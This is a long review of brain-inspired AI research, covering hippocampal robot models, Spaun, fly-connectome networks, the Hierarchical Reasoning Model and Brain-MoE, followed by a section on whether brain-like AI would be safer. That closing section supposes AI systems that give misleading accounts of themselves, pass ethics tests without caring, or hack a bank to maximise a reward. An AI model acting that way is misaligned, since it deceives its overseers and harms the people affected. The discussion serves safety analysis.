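Model 2 recovered in 69 of the 80 runs and EMCL in 14, even though Model 2 was not trained on kidnappings. Its advantage was smaller when nobody moved the robot. In 14 such scenarios, Model 1 and Model 2 each had the lowest average error in five, and EMCL in four. All five of Model 1's wins were in scenarios that began at the centre of the home, the starting point built into its network.

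The experiment is weaker evidence that the hippocampal layout caused the improvement. MCL and EMCL didn't use the camera, so both new models had more information. Model 1 also bases its guess on its previous position estimate, which is wrong after a kidnapping, while Model 2 can infer the position from the current image. An engineer could have made that change without knowing anything about the hippocampus.

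Nakashima and colleagues also point to the 200 units that stand for CA3 and the dentate gyrus in Model 2. Some of these units had the same activity everywhere in the home, which the researchers compare with the sparse activity of real CA3, where relatively few cells respond in any one place. But the network might not be using the units whose activity never changes.

Anatomy determined the system's broad division into parts and many of the links between them. Nakashima and colleagues chose the algorithms, the size of each variable and the 75–25 split, and they acknowledge that some of the paths they added and regions they combined are hypotheses. They also accept an arrow in the model that runs in the opposite direction to the real projection, because the projection could carry the error signal that travels backwards along the arrow during learning. This makes the anatomical constraint much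 looser, since a projection in either direction can justify the same link.

### Joining modules across the brain

Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa intended their hippocampal design as a possible module in a larger system. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* sets out a plan for that system, in which every module is a probabilistic generative model. If each team picked its own machine-learning method, the modules would be hard to connect and harder to train together. Probabilistic modules can exchange probabilities for any variable they share, and the SERKET (Symbol Emergence in Robotics Toolkit) framework connects them this way.

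For example, suppose an object is either a cup or a bowl, and a vision module gives a 60% probability that it is a cup, while a touch module gives 80%. If cups and bowls are equally common and the two senses provide independent evidence, multiplying the two modules' probabilities for each object and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives a combined probability of about 86% that it is a cup. Each module can then adjust to the combined answer, so the vision module can learn from touch. The aim is a robot whose modules all keep learning together from its experience.

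Researchers have built parts of a whole-brain architecture. Robots running prototype models have learned to categorize and use objects, connect them with words, and name places with help from people. But Miyazawa and colleagues based the main prototype on a 1999 hypothesis by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, not directly on a brain reference architecture (BRA). Doya proposed that the neocortex finds patterns without being given answers, the basal ganglia learn from rewards, and the cerebellum learns from corrections. The designers therefore took three large parts and a type of learning for each from the brain, but they chose the models inside each part. In 2022, researchers were still matching the probabilistic models to a BRA.

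The kidnapped robot system went further by using a newer version of SERKET to connect modules based on a BRA, but Nakashima and colleagues didn't train the modules together. MCL needed no training, and they trained the network on positions that MCL had already estimated.

### Spaun

A team at the University of Waterloo in Canada had joined many more brain regions in a working program ten years earlier. Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, introduced Spaun, which has 2.5 million simulated neurons that fire in pulses. Stewart and Eliasmith (2014), in *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*, report 60 billion connections between these neurons.

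Spaun receives small images of characters, each shown for 150 milliseconds, and responds by drawing with a simulated arm. The letter A followed by a number specifies which of eight tasks to do.

| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Redraw a handwritten digit in the same style | Reproduced the style |
| Recognition | Identify a handwritten digit | 94% correct; people get about 98% |
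| Reward learning | Find the best of three options as the odds change | Adapted its choices |
| List memory | Write out a list of digits | Best at the start and end of a list, like people |
| Counting | Start at one number and count up by another | Reaction times similar to people's |
| Questions | Find the digit in a given position, or the position of a given digit | Produced a new prediction about human behaviour |
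| Pattern completion | Learn from "0 0 7 4 → 7 4" how to complete "0 0 1 4 → ?" | Solved |
| Reasoning | Complete "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?" | 88% after adjustment; people average 89% |

The human figure for reasoning comes from only five of the 36 problems in a standard intelligence test, so the comparison is narrower than it looks. Spaun's main achievement is that it does all eight tasks with the same circuits and switches between them without a programmer's help.

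List memory shows how it does this. Spaun compresses the image of a digit into a pattern of activity that stands for the number, combines that pattern with another that stands for its position, and adds the result to its memory. For the list 1, 7, 2:

memory = ONE ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2 + TWO ⊗ P3

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which combines two patterns so that a program can later recover one using the other. To recall the second digit, Spaun undoes the combination with P2, which leaves a noisy version of SEVEN. The simulated basal ganglia control the order of these steps by changing which areas exchange information. They direct the list into memory while it is on screen and send the contents of memory to the arm when a question mark appears.

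Neuroscientific findings determined Spaun's areas, their connections and neurotransmitters, and how quickly its synapses respond. Eliasmith's team decided how the model would represent and process information, drawing on what researchers believed about each area. They then used mathematical optimisation to find connection strengths that would produce the desired computations. In effect, they dealt with underdetermination by choosing a function that the wiring allowed.

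Spaun shows that one such set of choices can work, but the brain may use another. Comparisons with people give these choices some support. On a fast list-memory test, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the 95% confidence interval for 40 versions of the model, and the team hadn't adjusted Spaun to fit those averages.

Spaun also learns very little. Its connection strengths change only in the reward task, so it couldn't learn to read a new letter by seeing it many times. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* criticises Spaun as hard to extend because no single theory of machine learning governs all its parts. The 2018 doctoral thesis *Spaun 2.0* partly answers this criticism with a version with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. But people had to build the additions, whereas the probabilistic approach aims for a robot that acquires new skills through experience.

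### Functional whole-brain models

In May 2026, Mario Senden and colleagues proposed another route in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, which is to fix the wiring from anatomy and let training determine much of what each region does. Their models would have to meet four criteria. The structure must come from measured connections and regional biology, such as cell densities. The activity must follow continuous-time equations and continue even when the model has no task. The model must perform several kinds of task, and it must produce signals that researchers can compare with brain scans, electrical recordings and behaviour.

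Developers would first adjust the model until its activity at rest looked realistic, and then train it on tasks without letting it drift too far from the biology. In its simplest form, the training would minimise a total such as:

total = task error + λ × biological mismatch

The designers choose λ, the weight given to the mismatch with biology when it is added to the task error. Suppose one version of a model has a task error of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5, while another has 0.2 for both. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.15 and 0.22, so training favours the first version. With λ at 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, so training favours the second. The designers also choose the tasks, the equations for each population of neurons, and the measure of mismatch. Anatomy supplies the connections, the delays along them, and some properties of each region.

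With this approach, designers don't have to guess each circuit's function beforehand. Senden and colleagues cite a model by Weidler and colleagues of the frontal and parietal areas that control movement, with each area's capacity based on real cell counts. After training on a difficult manipulation task, the model's lateral prefrontal cortex specialised in planning goals and its premotor cortex in sequencing movements, although nobody had assigned those roles. But training can also produce a function the brain doesn't use, as it did in some of the fly models. Senden and colleagues accept that the data are too sparse to identify a single correct model, and they expect to end up with a collection of models.

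No functional whole-brain model exists yet. Senden and colleagues would start with single systems, such as the visual areas that recognise objects, and eventually assemble a whole-brain model from a shared library of trained modules. They don't expect a complete, autonomous model within ten years and admit that "The very idea may be a fantasy", but they think the attempt is worthwhile for what researchers would learn from it.

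### Progress on the 2021 roadmap

Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap has four milestones, and none of the published work shows that the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative has reached any of them.

| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wiring map of almost the whole brain | In progress |
| Component diagrams covering almost the whole brain | In progress, mostly for separate regions |
| Integrated software covering almost the whole brain | Not built |
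| Continued search for general AI, under constraints that change as neuroscience advances | Has to wait for the integrated software |

The wiring map has advanced furthest, mainly because of language models. *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, a record in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, covers a project led by Yamakawa that runs until March 2027. According to the project's report for the 2023 financial year, the wiring database contained about 250 papers. Ashihara's extraction software has since processed about 20,000. These figures show how many papers have been processed more than how much of the brain has been mapped, because a thousand papers on the hippocampus would add little to a map of the brain stem. The share of brain regions whose main inputs and outputs are in the database would be a better measure, but the Initiative doesn't appear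 to have published it.

Component diagrams cover parts of the hippocampal system, the neocortex, the basal ganglia and the amygdala, among others. The architecture for imagination spans more of the brain but is only a rough draft. A programmer building a whole brain today would have detailed designs for some regions, contradictory designs for others, and none for many of the rest.

Progress towards integrated software has been slowest. The kidnapped robot system covers only the hippocampus and its surroundings, so Spaun is still closer to integrated software than anything built from a BRA. The 2023 KAKEN report lists software for several brain organs as future work. Yamakawa's group planned to run such software in virtual versions of partner laboratories' experiments and compare its behaviour and activity with the laboratories' data. This would test the component diagrams directly without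 requiring software for a whole brain.

The Initiative's more recent announcements don't suggest a sudden change. Two years after the first roadmap, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2023) returned to the question of how to finish the project. WBAI's *The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* was for sharing BRA data and papers describing them. Yamakawa reported no milestone in an April 2026 call for award nominations.

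Yamakawa doesn't expect integrated software to be general AI straight away. Something may still be missing even when all the components seem to work together, and Yamakawa expects developers to find out what it is at that stage. They could find some of the gaps earlier by merging two small programs, such as the one that names rooms and the one that finds the charger, to test whether components built for different tasks can share a circuit.

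## Whether brain-like structure makes AI more capable

Nobody has built a general AI system from a brain reference architecture, so the evidence on capability comes from smaller experiments. Researchers give a network some feature of the brain and test whether the network does better at a task.

### Reasons for doubt

The best-known argument against building in this kind of structure is in *The Bitter Lesson*, where Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use increasing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, while most researchers had been trying to program an understanding of chess. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods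 beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, which is why researchers keep adding it, but progress then levels off.

The argument against built-in structure depends on computation getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. At that rate, a general method would catch up with a structured system that is ten times as efficient in less than seven years, but only if the structured system can't use the extra computation equally well.

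Sutton's examples are about researchers' ideas of how people think. A wiring map is a measurement, so it isn't quite what Sutton criticises. His criticism applies more to a component diagram, because it contains the designer's guesses. Sutton also accepts some structure, including convolution, in which an image network applies the same small filter at every position. That idea came partly from research on the visual cortex. The modules in a whole-brain architecture would also mostly learn, so they could use more computation. But the links between them would stay fixed, and more computation might not make up for a missing link.

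Another reason for doubt is that some features of the brain may exist only because of biological limits. Unlike software, a brain has to grow from a small genome, fit inside a skull and run on the energy in food. For example, the imaginary zone maker in the architecture for imagination might be unnecessary in software, which can copy its data.

Learning may be another example. Developers train nearly all current AI with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust every connection in a network. Sakana AI (2026), a company that takes many of its ideas from nature, calls this method biologically impossible. Engineers who restricted themselves to what neurons can do would have to give up their most successful training method. But other features of the brain can be useful in AI. Only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at once, which saves energy, and Sakana AI reports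 that a similar approach saves energy in language models with billions of parameters. Researchers therefore have to test whether each feature helps.

Capable AI already exists without a neuroanatomical design. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The neuroscientist Renato Duarte writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the systems behind recent achievements in AI owe surprisingly little of how they work to neuroscience.

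These results weaken the argument that the space of possible designs is too large to search without the brain as a guide. Anatomy could still be useful, because a brain-like system might reach the same level with less data or energy.

### What a fair test needs

If a company gives its new model a brain-like structure, more training data and twice as many parameters, and the model beats the old one, nobody can tell which change helped. In a fair test, researchers train one network with the brain-like structure and another with that structure shuffled or removed, and keep the number of parameters, the data and the training the same.

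Researchers can shuffle a wiring map by swapping the ends of connections. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the rewired network connects A to D and C to B. Each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but repeated swaps destroy larger patterns such as loops and pathways. If the real wiring still performs better than the shuffled version, the reason must be something other than how many connections each neuron has.

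Dhiman's work on the fly's visual network shows how much the control matters, because the real wiring's apparent advantage over a random network came from its starting settings. In the first comparison, both networks started from settings that earlier training had tuned to the real wiring. After five more training steps, the real wiring had an average error of 0.514 and the random network 0.698. When both started from the same untrained settings, the random network's error was lower by 0.002.

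Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on software built from a BRA. A test of the kidnapped robot system would compare it with a network that has the same camera, number of units and training, but shuffled hippocampal links.

### Networks built from fly wiring

The clearest positive result comes from the complete map of the male fruit fly's nervous system. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, turned the map into an artificial network with about 25.6 million connections. The map determined only which neurons connect. Each connection started with a random strength, which training then adjusted. The rewired networks used for comparison had the same size and training budget.

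In one task, the networks added two whole numbers totaling at most 100. Cho and colleagues trained them on 3,584 sums and tested them on 792 others. If 38 + 45 was in the training set, 45 + 38 could not be in the test. The network with the real wiring averaged 92.8% correct over four training runs, and three rewired networks averaged 67.9% over eight. Luck still had a large effect, since the worst run with the real wiring scored only 78.8%.

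The other task used a vocabulary of 100 words. The network received signals through the neurons that carry sensations from the fly's legs and had to describe them. The signals might represent strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another. Cho and colleagues then reversed the order of the events and wrote a correct description for each version. To pass, the network had to score both correct pairings of scene and description above both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the scores pass, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

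Averaged over four methods of connecting the words to the network, the real wiring passed 61.6% of these tests and the rewired networks passed 44.2%. Using one of these methods, Cho and colleagues compared the real wiring with 20 rewired networks. The real wiring scored 71.4%, and the best rewired network scored 58.9%. If the real wiring were no different from the others, it would come first among the 21 networks about 5% of the time.

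Surprisingly, a fly's wiring helped with tasks that no fly does, but the detailed map may not have been necessary. In the real network, about 30% of connections have a matching connection in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% after rewiring. Signals from the legs also take longer routes to the output neurons than in the rewired network. If two-way connections explain the advantage, an engineer could add them to any network without knowing which fly neuron connects to which. Cho and colleagues suggest testing this with rewired networks that keep such features.

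Dhiman found no advantage for fly wiring, but differences in method may explain some of the conflict with Cho and colleagues' result. Dhiman stopped after five or ten training steps and made so few swaps that at least two-thirds of the connections stayed in place, while Cho and colleagues trained for much longer and left less than 1% in place. Other results are mixed. For example, Cho and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which random structures did about as well as biological ones.

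*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes tests of the fruit fly's wiring on tasks such as recognising colours and shapes and telling quantities apart. The real wiring did best among networks that use little wiring. This fits the argument from biological limits quite well. Short connections save space and energy in a fly's head, but a programmer may be free to choose a network with longer ones.

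### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A larger claim for brain-like structure came from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from evidence that higher areas of the cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones. Their model, HRM, has a slow module intended for planning and a fast one intended for details. If x is the puzzle, H the state of the slow module and L the state of the fast one, each cycle runs:

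new L = fast(L, H, x), repeated several times

new H = slow(H, L), once

After a few cycles, the model reads its answer from H. An outer loop can then send both states back through the model up to 16 times to improve the answer.

HRM had only 27 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large language model's. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They also found that after training, activity in the slow module had about three times the dimensionality of activity in the fast one, which they likened to the ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the difference in dimensionality makes the model work.

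ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then analysed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. To test whether the hierarchy mattered, researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task and it used less computation.

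The outer loop mattered much more. One round of revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Revision resembles something people do, but ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already had a similar loop.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) went further and removed HRM's hierarchy. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network to update both the current answer and a set of working notes. The table shows results on very hard Sudoku puzzles for TRM and for two versions that each restore a feature of HRM.

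| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 10 million | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's learning shortcut | 5 million | 56.5% |

Splitting the network in two made it perform worse on this task, even though it doubled the number of parameters. The learning shortcut hurt performance far more. A program would normally trace an error back through every update in a cycle, but HRM traces it only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues chose this shortcut partly to save memory and partly because it is more biologically plausible.

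Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, also found that a looping transformer without the hierarchy solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. They then interfered with each module to see what it did. In Sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution. Stopping its updates after the first step lowered accuracy by 9 points, while freezing the fast module made almost no difference. In mazes, the developing path was mainly in the fast module. Replacing that module's state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points.

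The modules therefore didn't keep the roles their designers intended. Developers of a whole-brain architecture could have the same problem when they replace a rule-based stub with a learning module.

### A planner with roles from the prefrontal cortex

Brain-inspired structure can also organise several copies of an existing language model. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, did this because GPT-4 often proposed impossible moves that it could recognise as impossible when asked about them separately. Their planner gives each copy a different role:

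| Module | What it does | Comparable brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Sets intermediate goals | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes actions | None given |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the result of an action | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how far the result is from the goal | Orbitofrontal cortex |
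| Orchestrator | Decides whether a goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs under set rules, the planner solved nearly seven times as many three-disk problems as GPT-4 alone. On a difficult set of block-stacking problems with misleading names, it solved 27.4%, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step. The gain was much smaller on general questions that require several steps of reasoning, where the score rose from 84.7% to 87.7%.

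Some of the comparisons test the structure directly. In one, several copies of GPT-4 without separate roles debated the answer and solved only 7.3% of the block-stacking problems, so using more copies wasn't enough. Mondal and colleagues also removed modules one at a time on the Tower of Hanoi. Without the monitor, 31% of proposed moves were illegal, while removing other modules led to no illegal moves. Removing the task decomposer or the search through possible moves also reduced the number of problems solved.

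These tests are good evidence for dividing up the work, but they don't show that the division has to come from the brain. Reinforcement learning had already separated choosing an action from evaluating it and predicting its result. Mondal and colleagues say they needed the monitor, the most important module, because language models break rules. A designer who didn't know about the anterior cingulate cortex could have added a monitor for the same reason. A test of the brain's contribution would compare this arrangement with other sensible ways of dividing the same work.

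The brain became more prominent between versions of the paper. In the 2023 version, the matching brain regions appear mostly in the closing discussion, while the 2025 Nature Communications version is titled *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. The main results come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a separate monitor may be less useful for a newer model that checks its own moves.

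### One expert for each cortical network

The most thorough set of controls comes from Brain-MoE, a system that adds brain-based modules to existing models that process video, sound and text. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, used a common division of the human cortex into seven networks, including ones for vision, movement and attention. The regions in such a network tend to be active together. Brain-MoE is a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate decides how much each of several small modules contributes:

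output = original model's output + 4 × (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + … + g₇E₇)

Each E is the output of one expert, and the g's are weights that add up to 1. The original model doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues trained the experts using brain scans of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They divided the episodes into eight-second clips and found the cortical network that responded most strongly to each. For each clip, a language model then wrote a question that required an ability associated with that network. Each expert learned only from its own network's questions. The researchers then froze the part of each expert that picks out features and trained the rest on an unrelated test, such as questions about music.

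Zhang and colleagues tested brain-based experts in three models on five public tests, for a total of 15 combinations. The experts improved accuracy in all 15, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They also beat random experts of the same size, given the same final training, in 14 combinations and tied in the other, with an average lead of 3.3 points. The lead was statistically significant in six combinations after correction for 15 comparisons.

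But the random experts were not trained on *Friends*, so the lead could come from extra practice at answering questions about video and sound, however the questions were sorted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training other experts on the same questions, sorted randomly or by type of thinking. Until someone does that, their conclusion that the brain's organisation is a useful guide for designing AI goes further than the evidence.

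They tested part of the brain's contribution by shuffling the map from cortical networks to experts. The gate normally receives a prediction of how strongly each cortical network would respond to the question. Shuffling sends these predictions to the wrong experts, so the visual network's prediction might go to the movement expert. On the public tests, the model usually scored only slightly better with the correct map than with the shuffled one. The gate also uses the model's own internal state, so it may learn which experts to use without help from the map.

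The correct map did better on the *Friends* questions. For one model, it beat all 20 random maps. It also scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than a map that shifted every network by two places, a statistically significant difference for two of the three models. But the system had trained on the same questions, so this is weak evidence that the map would help with new ones.

The labels are also noisy. When Zhang and colleagues split the four viewers into pairs, the two pairs agreed on the most active network for only 35% of clips, compared with 14% by chance. Because the language model wrote each question to suit a particular ability, the experts may have learned more from how its questions represented the seven networks than from the scans. Sorting questions by ability without scans would test this too.

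Brain-MoE's seven experts work in parallel and don't send signals to one another, so the model uses the brain's division into parts but none of the connections between them. Even a clear success would therefore be little evidence about whether brain-like wiring makes AI more capable.

### Data, energy and the limits of scaling

Supporters of brain-inspired AI can accept that transformers are highly capable and still want something better. Sakana AI argues that living things learn continuously and need far less data to cope with new situations. It would still want systems as efficient as the brain even if larger transformers reached general intelligence. It doesn't expect to need to copy a real brain, so its argument supports learning from biology more than following a wiring map.

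Controlled comparisons give some support to the claim about data. If evolution has stored something useful in an animal's wiring, a network with that wiring should learn more from the same examples, as the fly network did in both of its tasks. HRM is weaker evidence, because an ordinary transformer did nearly as well with the same training. Wang and colleagues emphasised that HRM needed only about 1,000 examples, but on ARC-AGI it saw far more, because its training included up to 1,000 altered versions of each task, with changes such as rotated grids or swapped colours.

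None of these experiments tests whether brain-like structure helps with continual learning. When an ordinary network learns a new task, it can overwrite the connection strengths it needed for an old one. Brain-like structure might help, since a long-standing theory holds that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which changes slowly. Researchers could teach the same series of tasks to two systems, one with a hippocampus-like module and one with the same amount of memory arranged differently, then measure how well each still performs the first task.

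A little evidence suggests that brain-like structure could reduce energy use. Cho and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McAllister and colleagues, in which small pieces of the fly's wiring performed about as well as random networks, but did better once the resources needed for connections were taken into account. They were also more robust to the loss of neurons. Whether this would save electricity depends on the hardware. Sakana AI reports more immediately useful energy savings for sparse language models, which required new software for graphics chips but did not require an anatomical map.

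The boldest claim is that brain-like structure will matter most once making transformers larger no longer improves them. Llion Jones, Sakana AI's chief technology officer and one of the transformer's inventors, has questioned whether scaling will be enough. Sakana AI also warns that a new approach may perform worse at first, as neural networks did for decades before they overtook other methods in the 2010s. That possibility is a fair reason to keep funding unusual research, but proponents could also use it to excuse almost any disappointing result.

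Current evidence doesn't show an advantage that grows with scale. HRM's lead over the ordinary transformer shrank as both got more rounds of revision, which is what Sutton would predict. Brain-MoE's experts also added fewer points to models that already did well on a test. That could be because those models had less room to improve, since the brain-based experts added about two and a half times as many points as the random ones whatever the starting score. A better test would be to train networks with real and shuffled wiring at several sizes, with more data and computation each time, and measure whether the gap widens or closes.

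## Whether brain-like structure makes AI safer

A brain-based system that was no more capable than a transformer could still be worth building if it were safer. The case for its safety combines three claims: it would share human values, engineers would find its parts easier to understand, and knowledge of human disorders would help them diagnose its faults. Each claim needs its own evidence, because engineers could understand a system perfectly and still find that it has dangerous goals.

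### Shared values

Yamakawa's claim about values in the 2017 Future of Life Institute interview was a prediction, and nobody appears to have tested it. The systems built so far provide little evidence for or against it. Spaun recalls the start and end of a list best, as people do, but it was never in a situation where it could gain anything by lying. Similar memory is also weak evidence of similar values, since kind and cruel people show much the same recall pattern.

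Even an AI that shared human values might not protect humans. In an interview, Yamakawa expressed the personal view that intelligence itself is worth preserving. Yamakawa suggested that if people lived alongside intelligent extraterrestrials, people might come to value the survival of intelligence above that of the human race. An AI that shared this human value might have no special reason to favour people.

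In 2021, Yamakawa presented the brain mainly as a way to narrow the search for general AI, which was more a change of emphasis than a retraction of earlier arguments. Yamakawa also proposed checks that measure how closely a design follows the brain, but a system could pass them and still have harmful goals.

### Parts that engineers can understand

Yamakawa also said in the interview that general intelligence depends on many interconnected learned features, which people can't separate by hand. A whole-brain architecture should be easier to take apart because its designers assemble it from functional parts. In the two-lever system, for example, an engineer who suspects a fault can check whether the dopamine component is sending the right prediction error.

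Brain-like structure makes AI safer only if the components keep to their assigned jobs, and the modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model didn't. A component corresponding to the neocortex would also contain most of the system's knowledge, so an engineer who knew its overall job would still know little about its contents.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, warns against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. He gives four reasons in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026). Some knowledge may be too hard to describe, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. A brain-like system would have millions of pieces of knowledge to examine, and the system would keep changing as it learned. Finally, a company that kept pausing its system to inspect it could lose to one that didn't.

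Clearly labelled components wouldn't remove the problem of understanding all the knowledge a system contains. If it has 5 million pieces of knowledge and a person needs ten minutes to understand each, the first inspection would take more than 400 years of full-time work. If 1% of the pieces then change every week, about 200 people would have to work full time to keep up. Software could do much of this work, and Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a safety plan.

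### Diagnosing faults from human disorders

If a system has parts that match brain regions, its failures might resemble the effects of known brain injuries or illnesses. Damage tests use this idea in reverse, starting from a known fault. Nobody appears to have found an unexpected fault in a working AI system by noticing that it resembled a human disorder.

Doctors have an advantage that engineers would lack, because their patients' brains are all built to roughly the same plan. A program can fail in ways no brain does, for instance when one component sends its output a step late. Psychiatrists also usually can't identify a faulty circuit, so they diagnose most disorders from behaviour and from what patients tell them, and an AI could give a misleading account of itself.

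Byrnes thinks an AI based on only part of the brain would probably share a fault with people who have sociopathy. Such people can understand ethics well enough to answer questions about what is honourable, but they have little desire to act on the answers. A safety test that asked an AI such questions would therefore miss the fault that matters most.

### Learning and steering

*Two subsystems*, part of a series that Byrnes began in 2022 and revised in January 2026, divides the brain by how its parts get their abilities. In Byrnes's account, more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. Byrnes calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains specific reactions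 and drives that evolution wrote into the genome.

Hunger shows how the two work together. When the body runs short of food, cells in the hypothalamus produce the sensation of hunger and reward the cortex for getting food. The cortex then learns ways to get it, such as opening a fridge or ordering a pizza. The hypothalamus has no concept of a pizza, but without the reward the cortex would have no reason to order one. In the equation for actor-critic learning, the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward, *r*.

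Byrnes uses vision to explain why evolution needed both systems. A dark shape that expands overhead often means a bird is attacking, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. The genome can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns, so the neurons that will represent the shape can't be known in advance. Instead, the genome connects the reaction to a simpler visual system in the brainstem. The same difficulty makes social drives hard to explain, since the Steering Subsystem somehow has to reward kindness to a friend without starting with a concept of friendship.

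On this account, people and squirrels want different things mainly because their broadly similar learning systems have different rewards. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, illustrates the effect by imagining a program trained on the board game Othello with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Reversing the two signs produces a program that becomes extremely good at losing, although almost all its code is the same.

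A small example shows how this happens. Suppose two care-home robots have identical learning software. Each can tidy a shelf or comfort an upset resident. Robot A gets a reward of 1 for tidying and 0 for comforting, while Robot B gets the opposite. Each robot starts with a value of 0 for both actions and updates it after every attempt:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The first reward raises an action's value to 0.1, the second to 0.19, and the tenth to about 0.65. The unrewarded action stays at 0. If each robot has tried each action ten times, Robot A prefers shelves and Robot B prefers residents.

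Both robots may also have learned that a calm voice soothes an upset person. Robot B uses this knowledge to comfort people, while Robot A has a use for it only when someone is standing in front of a shelf. Testing only what the robots know about people would reveal no difference between them.

### What happens if engineers copy only the learning part

Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers could give an AI into three groups:

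| Kind of drive | Example | Found in capable people? | Likely in AI by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, at least early in learning | Yes | Yes |
| Human but not needed for intelligence | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness | Usually | No |
| Not found in any animal | Increasing a bank balance | No | Yes |

The danger is that developers have reason to copy only some human motives. The system needs curiosity to learn much, but developers can do without sympathy, and nobody knows how the brain produces it. A reward for increasing a bank balance is easy to program and would work well until the system became capable enough to hack the bank. The likely result is a capable agent whose motives are unlike a human's, even though most of its design came from the human brain.

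This argument depends on the claim that general intelligence doesn't require social drives. Byrnes points to people with sociopathy, autism and schizophrenia, whose social drives are unusual in different ways, and to a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, but they also have some social drives, as Byrnes acknowledges for sociopathy, and they grew up among other people. These cases are good evidence that people with unusual social drives can have general intelligence, but weaker evidence that it could develop without any social drives.

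Byrnes also argues that kindness won't appear by itself. If the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, were always zero, the program would make random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes expects the same in people, though the evidence there is much less direct.

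Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way but doesn't expect catastrophe. As Byrnes summarises the argument, the neocortex is like a map on a table, with no goals of its own, so reverse-engineering it poses little danger. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a neocortex. A useful AI also needs something that makes it act, and its safety depends on what engineers choose for that purpose.

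### Objections to the split

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. They think evolution gave it specialised abilities, perhaps including some for understanding other people. If they are right, engineers who copied the cortex closely enough might also copy part of human social nature.

The genome is too small to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ connections, which gives Byrnes some support. But a short set of growth rules could still build a specialised social circuit. Newborns' interest in faces doesn't settle the matter either, because Byrnes attributes it to a brainstem mechanism, while an opponent could attribute it to innate circuitry in the cortex.

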